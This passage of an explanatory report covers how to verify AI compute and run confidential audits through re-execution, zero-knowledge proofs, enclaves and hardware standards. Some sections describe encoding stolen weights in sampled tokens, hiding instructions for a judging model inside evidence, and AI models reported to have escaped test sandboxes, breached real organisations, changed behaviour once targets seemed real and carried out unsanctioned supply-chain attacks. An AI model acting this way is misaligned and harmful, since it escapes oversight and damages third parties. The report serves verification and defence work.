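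memorisation = average error on held-back data − error on the training example

If the transcript is genuine, each checkpoint should show a sharp rise in memorisation of the data from the segment just before it. Checkpoints invented to hide a join lack this rise, and real checkpoints from after a join show no memorisation of the data declared before it.

The memorisation test needs only about 1 per cent of the data in each segment, so the verifier can apply it to every segment. Choi and colleagues report that their new tests use 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. That is little compute for a small model, but for the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run it would occupy 128 H100s for about 107 days, compared with 8 days for repeating 0.1 per cent of the segments.

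They tested the method mainly on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. It detected joined runs, invented checkpoints and segments in which the developer had skipped part of the declared data. When they added an undeclared 5 per cent of computer code to one segment's data, the memorisation test did not detect this, because the verifier cannot test for data it does not know about. But the weights changed more than usual in that segment, and repeating it confirmed the addition.

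A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still go undetected. A developer might also avoid detection by using a lower learning rate than it declared, which would make the weights change less. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models, up to the 1 billion parameters tested, but weaker near the end of training. The largest gap today is probably reinforcement learning, where the method does not apply because the model generates its own training data and the developer cannot hash data that does not exist yet.

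A matching result also does not establish how much compute the developer used. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could hide other work by overstating the compute used for a declared job. For example, it could submit code containing useless calculations that it never ran, or claim to have run the same job more times than it did.

### Checking the answers a model gives

Re-execution also works for inference, and takes much less computation. Cankaya considers a developer that misreports 0.1 per cent of its answers. Repeating 3,200 randomly chosen exchanges would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it, however many users it serves. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, about three ordinary server processors could do this in a day, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate the rounding of the developer's chips.

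A verifier has to check a model's answers closely because they can carry secrets out of the building. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one at random. A cheat could instead choose among the plausible tokens so that their pattern encodes a message or, over time, a copy of a model's weights. If the verifier knows the seed behind the random choices, it can repeat them and see whether the software picked the expected tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that this check sharply limits what an attacker can hide, because inference is nearly deterministic once the seed is fixed.

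*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, adapts this to check compliance with an international agreement. All traffic from the prover's machines passes through a device the verifier controls, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the prover must show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts those outputs well.

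Information theory provides a measure of how well the permitted calculation explains a token. If the calculation gives the token a probability p, the token carries −log2(p) bits of unexplained information. A token with a probability of one half could carry one hidden bit, while a token with a probability of 99 per cent could carry only about 0.014 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues estimate that inference servers output about a terabyte of tokens a day. An attacker who could hide data in all of that output could steal the example model's 800 gigabytes of weights in less than a day, but the theft would take more than two years if only 0.1 per cent of the output was unexplained.

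The workshop paper describes three ways to repeat the calculation without exposing secrets. The prover can repeat it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can repeat it inside one that the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof. The system is still a design, with a prototype planned. It limits only what leaves the machines, so a forbidden training run could still take place inside, but the prover would struggle to get the resulting model out over the network.

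### Zero-knowledge proofs

Repeating part of a run requires loading the developer's data and weights onto a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The developer commits to the secret inputs, performs the calculation and produces a proof on its own machines. The verifier can then confirm that the calculation was correct without seeing the inputs or repeating the work. Many proof systems rewrite the calculation as equations between polynomials. A false result breaks the equations at almost every point, so the verifier needs to test them at only a few random points.

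Existing systems prove different things, and few cover training. Liang, Guo and colleagues (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026) and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare the main ones. The table gives their figures for the largest models.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning that changes few parameters | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
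| zkLLM | That a committed model produced an output | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | The score of a finished model on chosen text | 13 billion | About 2 minutes, after half an hour to commit to the weights |

The largest model in the table is about one-thirtieth the size of the example model, and the only system that proves full training handles a far smaller one. Even at Kaizen's 15 minutes a step, proving a million steps would take 28 years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. At that rate, proving the 66-day run would take about 90,000 years on the same chips.

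The zkLLMPoT system is much faster because it does not check how the developer trained the model. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score, and the auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. In the sample claim, the proof could support "passed test Y" but not "less than X FLOP".

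The timings also warrant some caution. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately, using artificial inputs and 512-token texts, and added up the results instead of timing a complete audit of a 13-billion-parameter model.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to check large models' inference with less computation, drawing on methods for comparing the internal activity of two networks. It too concerns a model's outputs, not its training.

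Earlier systems have a further weakness as evidence about training, because they replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic on whole numbers and so prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The difference hardly matters for a single answer, but a training run is a long chain of calculations in which small differences grow.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining proofs with re-execution. Before training, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and model design. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while taps hash the traffic between servers. When the auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips. The developer then proves that randomly chosen numbers from the calculation match the published hashes and follow from the declared procedure, including the rounding.

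The same sampling formula as before gives the number of values to check. If at least 1 per cent of the numbers in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them misses the error with a probability of about 10^-20. The taps are still necessary because without them a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for calculations that its cluster never performed.

This design could support the "less than X" part of the sample claim for a declared run. Each proof would add the FLOP of the current step to a running total and confirm that the total was still below the declared maximum. The design would not detect a separate run on other chips.

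The proposal estimates that the developer's costs would rise by 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, mostly because the run must be exactly repeatable. It also estimates that a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, or by about mid-2029, but this depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems.

The riskiest of these is proving the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change the weights. According to the proposal, nobody has yet done this for a model with even a million parameters. That presumably refers to proofs of the arithmetic the chips actually use, since Kaizen has proved full training steps for a larger network using whole numbers. If the problem cannot be solved, the protocol will need a new design.

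Even if the work finishes on time, the first version would cover only the initial training of dense models within one data centre. Mixture-of-experts architectures, reinforcement learning and training across several sites would each need an extension, and many of the most advanced models now depend on at least one of these.

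## Building a neutral place to examine confidential evidence

To repeat part of a training run, the verifier has to load the developer's weights and training data onto machines it trusts. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this, but they can't yet handle frontier training, so somebody has to examine the confidential evidence directly.

Sharing confidential material is risky for both the developer and the auditor. A developer that hands over its weights can never be sure of getting every copy back. The auditor often needs to keep its test secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model to answer them. Models can also be trained on test questions by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that about half had been trained on leaked test questions.

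Outside auditors usually send their questions through the developer's online interface, so the developer receives them in plain text. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the auditor has to take that on trust. Questions and answers also reveal only part of what a model can do. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares such tests to doing biology without a microscope. It describes a deeper level of access, called "de facto white-box", in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. An auditor with this access could look for a backdoor by measuring how strongly particular phrases affect the model's output. Ideally, a neutral site would offer this access and also hide the auditor's test from the developer.

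### Six questions about neutrality

Whether a site is neutral depends on who controls each part of the audit:

1. Who owns the machines?
2. Who can read the inputs?
3. Who can change the test?
4. Who sees the result?
5. Who can stop the audit?
6. Who pays?

The table applies these questions to four designs. A trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor, is often called an enclave.

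| Question | Developer's premises | Enclave on a commercial cloud | Jointly secured cluster | Cankaya's redundant machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Developer | Cloud company | Open to negotiation | Developer's side, auditor's side and a third party each supply a set |
| Can read the inputs | Developer | Nobody, unless someone breaks the enclave or the cloud company and chipmaker collude | Nobody outside the cluster, if the joint security works | All three sets of machines, but they can send out only the agreed answer |
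| Can change the test | Developer, if nobody is watching | Neither side without the other's approval | Neither side alone | Neither side alone, because both must sign the code |
| Sees the result | Both, but the developer may see it first | Whomever the two sides chose beforehand | Whomever the two sides chose beforehand | Both at once |
| Can stop the audit | Developer | Whoever launched the enclave, and in practice the cloud company | Probably either side | Any of the three, and the developer also controls the building |
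| Pays | Open to negotiation | Whoever launched the enclave | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation |

The first column describes a visit without special safeguards. Nobody has built the designs in the last two columns, so those columns describe what the designs are supposed to achieve.

If auditors work on the developer's premises, the weights don't have to move. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but say it is currently unfeasible. It does happen on a small scale: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has placed a tester inside Anthropic. A person with access to staff and code can also discover questions nobody had thought to ask, whereas a sealed machine can only run the test it was given. But the developer controls almost everything else. An auditor could file a hash of its test in advance to expose any later change, but the developer could still read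 the questions once the test ran on its computers.

### Testing a model inside a rented enclave

An enclave can hold secrets from both sides at once. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues call double-blind evaluation, the developer and the auditor work through six steps:

1. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company and pays for it.
2. Each asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and compares the report with the hashes it expects.
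3. If necessary, each uploads a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
4. Each uploads its real model or test over an encrypted connection, along with its code.
5. Each reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The code review creates a new problem because the code may contain trade secrets. But if the developer hides part of its code, that part could copy the auditor's questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues' solution uses the fact that even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. The developer may black out sensitive lines if the software confirms that those lines use only operations from an approved public list, none of which can send data out. The auditor can hide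 parts of its test code in the same way.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the pilot ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, so neither side owned the hardware. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's confidential model, and five rows of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential data.

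The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96 per cent of the time preparing and approving the calculation, even though there was almost nothing to review.

The 2026 pilot used real confidential material. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, and the industry consortium MLCommons supplied safety test questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the questions and scored the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private questions about harmful content in Singapore. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first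 time an enclave had protected both one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed test.

The pilot was less neutral than the design. Google developed the model, owned the cloud and ran the service that signed and checked the enclave's report. The protection depends on a cloud company and a chipmaker not colluding against the user, but here the cloud company was also the developer that the auditor wanted to keep out. The pilot also didn't fully follow the rule about hidden code. Gemini's software used some of Google's own functions, which would have taken too much engineering to replace, so nobody could inspect or approve all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps, but AVERI still had to trust Google on a point that the design was supposed to settle. They describe the test's setup but report no scores, so the pilot is evidence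 that organisations can carry out the procedure, but not evidence about the model's safety.

Whoever launches the enclave can also shut it down, so a developer who launches it could end a test that seems to be going badly. It would be fairer to have the auditor or a third party launch the enclave and to record any early shutdown as an unfinished audit.

The pilot was also limited in scale, running on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights of the 400-billion-parameter model used as an example in earlier sections take up 800 gigabytes, enough to fill ten such chips. Trask and colleagues name enclaves that span many machines as the next step. They also report that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does.

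Public bodies may help make the process routine. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and it plans to use the results in voluntary standards. OpenMined depends on grants and donations, according to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

### Linking the tested model to the one people use

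A developer could submit a safe model to the enclave and offer its customers a different one. The double-blind procedure has no step that rules this out. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that does, using hashes and a public log:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test. The auditor loads it into an enclave in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with its model.
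2. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links a hash of the model and a hash of the test to the score. The statement goes into the public log.
3. To serve customers, the developer loads its model into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the log and refuses to run if they differ.
4. The customer receives each answer with a signed statement that links it to the request, the model and the model's score.

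A customer who gets a harmful answer could use the statement to show a regulator that the audit missed a problem. The protocol also catches honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version. But a matching hash verifies only what the enclave hashed. If the developer adds a filter during the test and removes it for customers, the weights will still match, so the enclave should hash the surrounding software too.

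Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no AI chips. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip without an enclave. At those speeds, a test that needs a million tokens would take about six days in the enclave and less than 90 minutes on the chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the chip. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, which cost $2.61 even without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with AI chips to cost about five times as much as unprotected use, but it could be much cheaper, judging by the low overheads measured on newer Nvidia chips.

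The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a compressed version. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full model. Part of that gap may be due to chance, since the compressed model scored between 48.6 and 52.6 per cent in three set-ups.

The protocol lets a developer test a compressed model and then release the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from it. This could be dangerous if the test is meant to detect harmful knowledge. Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that scores above 55 per cent on a test of weapons knowledge. If compression lowered a model's score from above that limit to below it, the compressed model would pass, and the developer would release a full model that breaks the rule. For such tests, the auditor should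 insist on testing the exact version that customers will use.

### Machines that each side trusts separately

Each of these enclaves requires both sides to trust its manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking each of three enclaves. To fake every result, the attacker would have to break all three, and the chance of that is about 0.01 per cent. But breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the weights, and the chance of that rises from 5 per cent with one enclave to 14 per cent with three.

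The alternative to a commercial enclave is a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that both sides secure physically. A cluster of 128 H100s could repeat 0.1 per cent of the example run in about eight days. It would fit in 16 servers and draw about 160 kilowatts, so guards from both sides could watch it in one room. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the tasks that remain before verification with network taps can work.

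Guards can keep people away from the machines, but they can't tell whether the chips already contained a backdoor on arrival. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore advises the field to stop trying to build powerful processors that two rival states would both trust.

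Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem when confirming that an object is a warhead, because the owner can't let them learn its design. One system, CIVET, analyses radiation readings using jointly written software on very simple hardware, and inspectors see only a yes or a no. Such simple hardware can't run a language model, so Cankaya's design uses several sets of more complex machines and compares their answers.

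At least three small clusters would sit inside the prover's data centre behind an air gap, connected to the outside only through monitored fibres. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. They use different suppliers and software, so one hidden flaw is unlikely to affect them all. The environment might fit in three server racks. Every cluster can read the secrets, but a spy inside one would still need a way to get them out.

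### An audit from challenge to answer

Suppose the verifier wants to check whether an answer sent to a user came from a permitted model. The network taps have already given it hashes of all the traffic, and the prover has kept the original data. In Cankaya's design, the audit proceeds as follows:

1. **Challenge:** The verifier picks a series of hashes and sends its choice through a one-way fibre. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has a receiver but no laser. The prover watches the fibre for any signal travelling backwards.
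2. **Entry of evidence:** The prover supplies the original data, its description of what the data represents, and the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the software version and batch size. A splitter sends identical copies to all three clusters.
3. **Matching:** Each cluster hashes the data, compares the results with the verifier's hashes and reassembles the user's request and the answer.
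4. **Re-execution:** Each cluster repeats the calculation. A simple, secure controller gives the request to a fast AI chip without revealing the answer that the prover declared. The controller then compares the two answers itself, so a dishonest chip can't just copy the declared one.
5. **Test:** Each cluster checks the work against the rules, for example by looking up the model on the permitted list.
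6. **Release:** The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short message passes through a gateway that removes hidden signals, and both sides receive it. If there is no problem, the message might contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

The audit can also fail in three ways. If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data matches but the repeated calculation gives a different result, the prover may have lied about the job or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides have to investigate. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the environment and the disagreement leads to an investigation. One side could therefore use its cluster to block an unwelcome verdict, but doing so would draw attention.

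After the audit, the clusters still hold the prover's secrets in memory. Overwriting that memory with random data, as in Cankaya's check on the prover's own servers, would remove the secrets, but overwriting solid-state drives would take hours. The random data may also miss spare capacity on the drives, so cautious parties might agree to leave drives out of the clusters or destroy them after each audit.

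The evaluation environment needs stricter protection against leaks than the rest of the data centre because machines that the verifier controls work there directly on the prover's weights and customer data. Cankaya would tolerate about a thousand hidden bits a second from the rest of the data centre, but warns that even a few bits leaked from the evaluation environment could matter.

At least two practical questions remain open. Both sides would have to accept the device that feeds data into the splitter. They would also have to choose between an environment in every data centre, which would create more places where secrets could leak, and a shared one, which would require sensitive data to leave the prover's building.

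### Answers that reveal too much

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal up to one bit of information, so 20 answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. Extracting the example model's 800 gigabytes of weights this way would take about 17,500 years at a million questions a day. Short secrets, such as the learning rate or the source of some training data, are at greater risk because a verifier could work them out from a few dozen well-chosen questions.

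The two sides can limit leaks by agreeing on the questions in advance and setting a total number of bits that the answers may reveal. A score with 1,000 possible values carries up to ten bits, while "pass" or "fail" carries one. Deliberate faults can leak a bit each, so they have to count towards the limit too.

Repeated tests also help developers game the auditor's questions. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site, then published the best score. If 27 equally good versions each take a test whose scores typically vary by 2 points through chance, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. An auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish all the scores, or at least the number of attempts.

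### When an AI model judges the evidence

A simple calculation cannot answer some questions, such as whether a customer used a model to plan fraud. A language model inside the secure environment could read the evidence and return only a verdict. An open-source prototype from 2026, the auditor in a box, runs an openly available model in an enclave. The two sides first sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the instructions to the model and the permitted outputs. In one example, a company may ask only what share of a user's conversations are about work, and it receives only totals. The prototype is a demonstration and is not yet secure, because anyone can sign in as both parties.

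The judging model will make mistakes, and most of its accusations may be false if violations are rare. Suppose it reads 100,000 records, of which 10 are violations. If it catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other records, it will report 9 real violations and about 1,000 false ones. The prototype therefore lets the accused party appeal by correcting an error in the data or proposing another question whose answer would clear that party. The model considers the appeal inside the enclave. A public record of appeals would expose anyone who kept resubmitting small changes until one worked.

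A dishonest party may also try to deceive the judging model by hiding instructions to it in the evidence. Because the model is openly available, the party can practise on a copy until the trick works. One defence is to approve several models and choose among them at random during the audit, so that the trick has to work on all of them. Each side could also add a private filter that the other can't study. Cankaya accepts some mistakes as long as cheats are likely enough to be caught and false alarms are rare. Nobody has yet shown that judging models meet this standard against a determined opponent.

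The judge also sees only the records that enter the box, so the verifier still needs the chip counts, taps or other evidence that the records are complete.

### Keeping the tested model inside

The designs described so far protect secrets from people, but the models under test can also escape. Two companies disclosed such escapes in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026).

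Anthropic then reviewed its own tests of hacking skills. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed.

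Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, attributes the breaches to a misconfigured test, although Fortune wrote that the Claude models "broke out". Checking the connections before each run could have caught the error. OpenAI's models got through a barrier that had an unknown flaw, which calls for a different remedy, several independent barriers.

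Paganini also reports that the three Claude models involved behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. A test site therefore can't rely on a model to stop when it notices a mistake. AISI has since found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply chain attacks in simulations. On 1 October 2026, the institute also described recent security changes to its tests and the work that remained.

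An enclave doesn't solve this problem by itself, because a model inside it can still use an open internet connection. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its test software, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. That would require measuring the software continuously, but the signed reports described earlier mostly cover what a machine loaded at the start. Continuous measurement also wouldn't stop a model that attacked an outside computer without changing the test software.

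These cases suggest several requirements for any neutral site that tests dangerous skills:

- **No outside connection:** The site should cut the connection physically where possible, and someone other than the person who set up the test should try to reach the internet from inside before each run.
- **Fictional targets:** The names and addresses in the test should not belong to real organisations, so that a connection left open by mistake is less likely to lead the model to one.
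- **Monitoring during the test:** A separate system that the model can't alter should stop the run at any sign of outside contact.
- **Complete records:** The site should keep a transcript of every run and check all of them for outside contact. If a reviewer had read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random, the chance of finding even one of the six affected runs would have been about 4 per cent.

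Monitoring and transcripts are harder to arrange in a double-blind test. Anthropic could find its incidents because it had the transcripts, but a developer in a double-blind test may never see what its model did. So before the test starts, the two sides need to agree on who will watch the model, who can stop it, and who will warn an outside organisation if the model gets out of the test environment.

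## Writing standards that an auditor can test against

Agreeing on the terms of the confidential tests in the previous section took more effort than the computing. A standard could settle many of those terms once, for every audit. It would also let one laboratory check another's work. At present, two honest laboratories could measure the same training run and report different compute totals.

A developer can save memory by repeating the whole forward pass during training, but the chips then perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. For the 400-billion-parameter example model, a meter in the chips would show 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's rule, which excludes the repetition, gives 3.6 × 10^25. Both figures are correct, but a developer that correctly reports 0.8 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule would have a meter reading of about 1.07 × 10^25,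 which is above the European threshold.

A standard for FLOP counts would first choose one definition. It would then set a test that any qualified laboratory can repeat, and a common format that lets an auditor read reports from Nvidia, AMD and Google chips with the same software. A meter can work without a standard, but the auditor then has to trust the maker's claims about its accuracy.

### Specifications, validations, management standards and laws

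A company's list of certificates and standards may mix documents that do very different jobs.

| Kind of document | Example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | SPDM, a protocol with which devices identify themselves | How parts from different makers exchange messages | Whether a given chip follows it, and whether the messages are true |
| Security validation | FIPS 140-3, for parts that hold keys and encrypt data | That a laboratory tested one version of a product | Everything outside the tested functions and version |
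| Management-system standard | ISO/IEC 42001, for companies that develop or use AI | That a company has procedures and follows them | Whether a particular figure is correct |
| Legal requirement | The AI Act's duty to notify the Commission | Who must do what, and the penalty | How to measure compliance, unless the law points to a standard |

NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* lists nine ISO standards, on subjects including product quality, data privacy, energy use and the safety of car electronics. An auditor could learn from them that the company keeps its procedures in order, but not how many operations a chip performed.

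ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A company that follows it sets an AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects its mistakes, and a certifier checks that it does. Following the standard probably leads a company to keep better records, which would help a later audit. But the certifier does not check how many FLOP a training run used, so a developer could hold the certificate and still report only a quarter of the true figure.

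### Standards for signed reports

Attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and software, has the most developed standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published an architecture for it in 2023 that names each role. The device, or attester, sends evidence about itself. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's key, and someone supplies reference values for the software. A verifier compares the evidence with these values and sends its finding to a relying party, which decides what to do.

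Nvidia currently both endorses its chips and supplies their reference values. The IETF's architecture separates these roles, so a treaty could have a joint body supply the reference values without requiring a new kind of report.

The architecture does not specify the report's format. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier and Fossati, 2026) proposes a format for devices that a host assigns to a virtual machine, which is how AI chips are used in confidential computing. The draft is an independent submission, not an agreed IETF standard.

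SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, specifies how a device communicates with whoever is checking it. The device proves its identity with a certificate, sends signed hashes of its firmware and sets up an encrypted session. DMTF, an association of computer companies, published version 1.4.0 as *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted SPDM in February 2026 as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). Nvidia has used the protocol in its AI chips since the H100.

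An audit contract should name the exact version of SPDM it requires. DMTF's *All Published Versions of dsp0277* lists two versions of a companion specification for encrypted messages, 1.3 and 2.0, with the same release date in December 2025.

Laboratories can test SPDM in detail. DMTF's *libspdm* is open reference code, so a laboratory can compare a chip's replies with those of a known implementation. SANBlaze's *SPDM V1 4* gives the set-up, the messages to send and the correct reply for each test. In one test, the tester sends two conflicting proposals for the encryption algorithms, and the device must return an error or not reply. But a chip with malicious firmware could pass every such test while sending a false hash in a correctly formed message.

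Two open designs exist for the part of the chip that signs the message. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, a root of trust that chipmakers can build into larger processors. OpenTitan, which the non-profit lowRISC leads with Google and others, began as a design for a separate security chip. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend either one for FlexHEG's guarantee processor. The H100 came out before Caliptra and uses Nvidia's own closed design. For newer chips, an auditor should ask the maker which version of an open design the chip contains, if any, because a company that helps write a design may not put it in every chip.

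### What the H100's security validation covers

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt data. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and NIST reviews the results. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then jointly validate the module, as NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) shows.

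The standard has four levels. At Level 2, opening the module must leave visible traces. Level 3 adds measures that resist a break-in or respond to it, and Level 4 also requires protection against fault injection, such as the voltage attacks described earlier.

The H100 has a Level 2 validation (certificate 5446), according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Corsec, a consultancy, helped Nvidia through the process, so its announcement needs to be checked against NIST's records. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), an archived copy of NIST's queue, shows the H100 under review on 24 July 2026, and sec-certs dates the previous certificate, 5445, to 28 July. The H100's certificate therefore probably dates from late July, nearly four years after Nvidia began shipping the chip.

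The Level 2 rating covers only the chip, not the server around it, although it sounds close to the tamper-evident hardware that Ansari recommends. The attackers who defeated confidential computing in 2025 went through the host processors. The laboratory tested how the chip handles keys and encryption, but not whether it reports its work accurately. A validation applies only to particular versions and settings. For instance, the Red Hat software with certificate 5445 is validated only "when operated in approved mode". An auditor should look up the H100's entry on NIST's website and compare the firmware version and settings with those of the chips on site.

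There is less evidence of validation for newer chips. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) records that Nvidia's Vera PSC module joined NIST's queue in August 2026 and was still under review on 6 November. Nvidia uses "PSC" for the security engine embedded in some of its hardware, and Vera is the host processor in its newest racks, so the review probably does not cover the AI chip.

NIST's *IUT List* (2026) shows which modules were in laboratories on 28 November. It names no Nvidia product and no AI chip for data centres, although one of its 226 entries is withheld. A listing is weak evidence in any case, because it means only that a vendor has a contract with a laboratory and has delivered the module. NIST has no detailed information at that stage.

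Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, is more flexible. Experts write a protection profile, a set of requirements for one type of product, and laboratories evaluate products against it. Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* requires that a machine refuse to run firmware changed outside the authorised update process. Protection against physical tampering is an extra for some uses, but a profile for AI servers could make it compulsory.

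The scheme also grades the strength of the attacker the laboratory imitates, from 1 to 5. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records a grade 3 evaluation of Nvidia's car software. A similar scale could express Ansari's distinction between companies, well-resourced groups and states, though a state with its own chip laboratory may exceed the top grade.

### What no standard covers yet

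None of these documents describes how an auditor can check the "less than X" part of the sample claim. The table lists the main gaps, the nearest existing work and the decisions a committee would have to make.

| Missing standard | Nearest existing work | What a committee would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A tested method for FLOP counts | The Commission's guidelines; counters in existing chips | Whether repeated calculations count, how to treat number formats, and the permitted error |
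| A format for workload certificates | General formats for attestation | Which hashes to include, and how to link hundreds of restarts into one run |
| Grades of tamper evidence for AI servers | The levels of FIPS 140-3; Common Criteria's grades of attacker | What equipment and how many hours an attacker would need to leave no trace |
| Specifications for taps and sensors | Commercial taps; laboratory current probes | What a device may send out, how fast it samples, and how it reports a fault |
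| Tolerances for re-execution | Values that researchers choose for each experiment | The permitted difference for each chip, format and length of segment |

Engineers could draft the certificate format now, because it mainly requires agreement. Setting a fair tolerance for re-execution requires measurements first. For a run on 16,000 chips, engineers would need to know how much honest repetitions of such a run differ.

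Power sensors have the same problem. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training, and argues that regulators need these error rates before they rely on power monitoring. The experiments described earlier measured false alarms only on single chips and servers, which is not enough evidence to set a pass mark for a data centre.

Standards also have to work on different kinds of hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists differences between chip designs and between cluster networks among the open challenges. A specification written for Nvidia's links and eight-chip servers would be of little use in a cluster of Google's chips.

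A common scale for whole audits is further along. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels by how much an auditor takes on trust. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The top two levels, which they consider infeasible today, probably require several of the missing standards.

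### A sample requirement

The following requirement for a chip's FLOP counter is an illustration, not part of any existing or proposed standard. It follows the form of the SPDM tests.

The chip must count every operation it performs, including repeated ones, separately for each number format. It must sign the total together with a random number from the auditor. The total must never fall when the chip loses power.

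Test:

1. The laboratory buys ten chips through ordinary sales channels and records the hash of their firmware.
2. It draws 50 jobs at random from a public program that generates matrix multiplications of many sizes, in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Ten of the jobs multiply only zeros.
3. It runs every job on every chip, with a new random number each time, and reads the signed totals.
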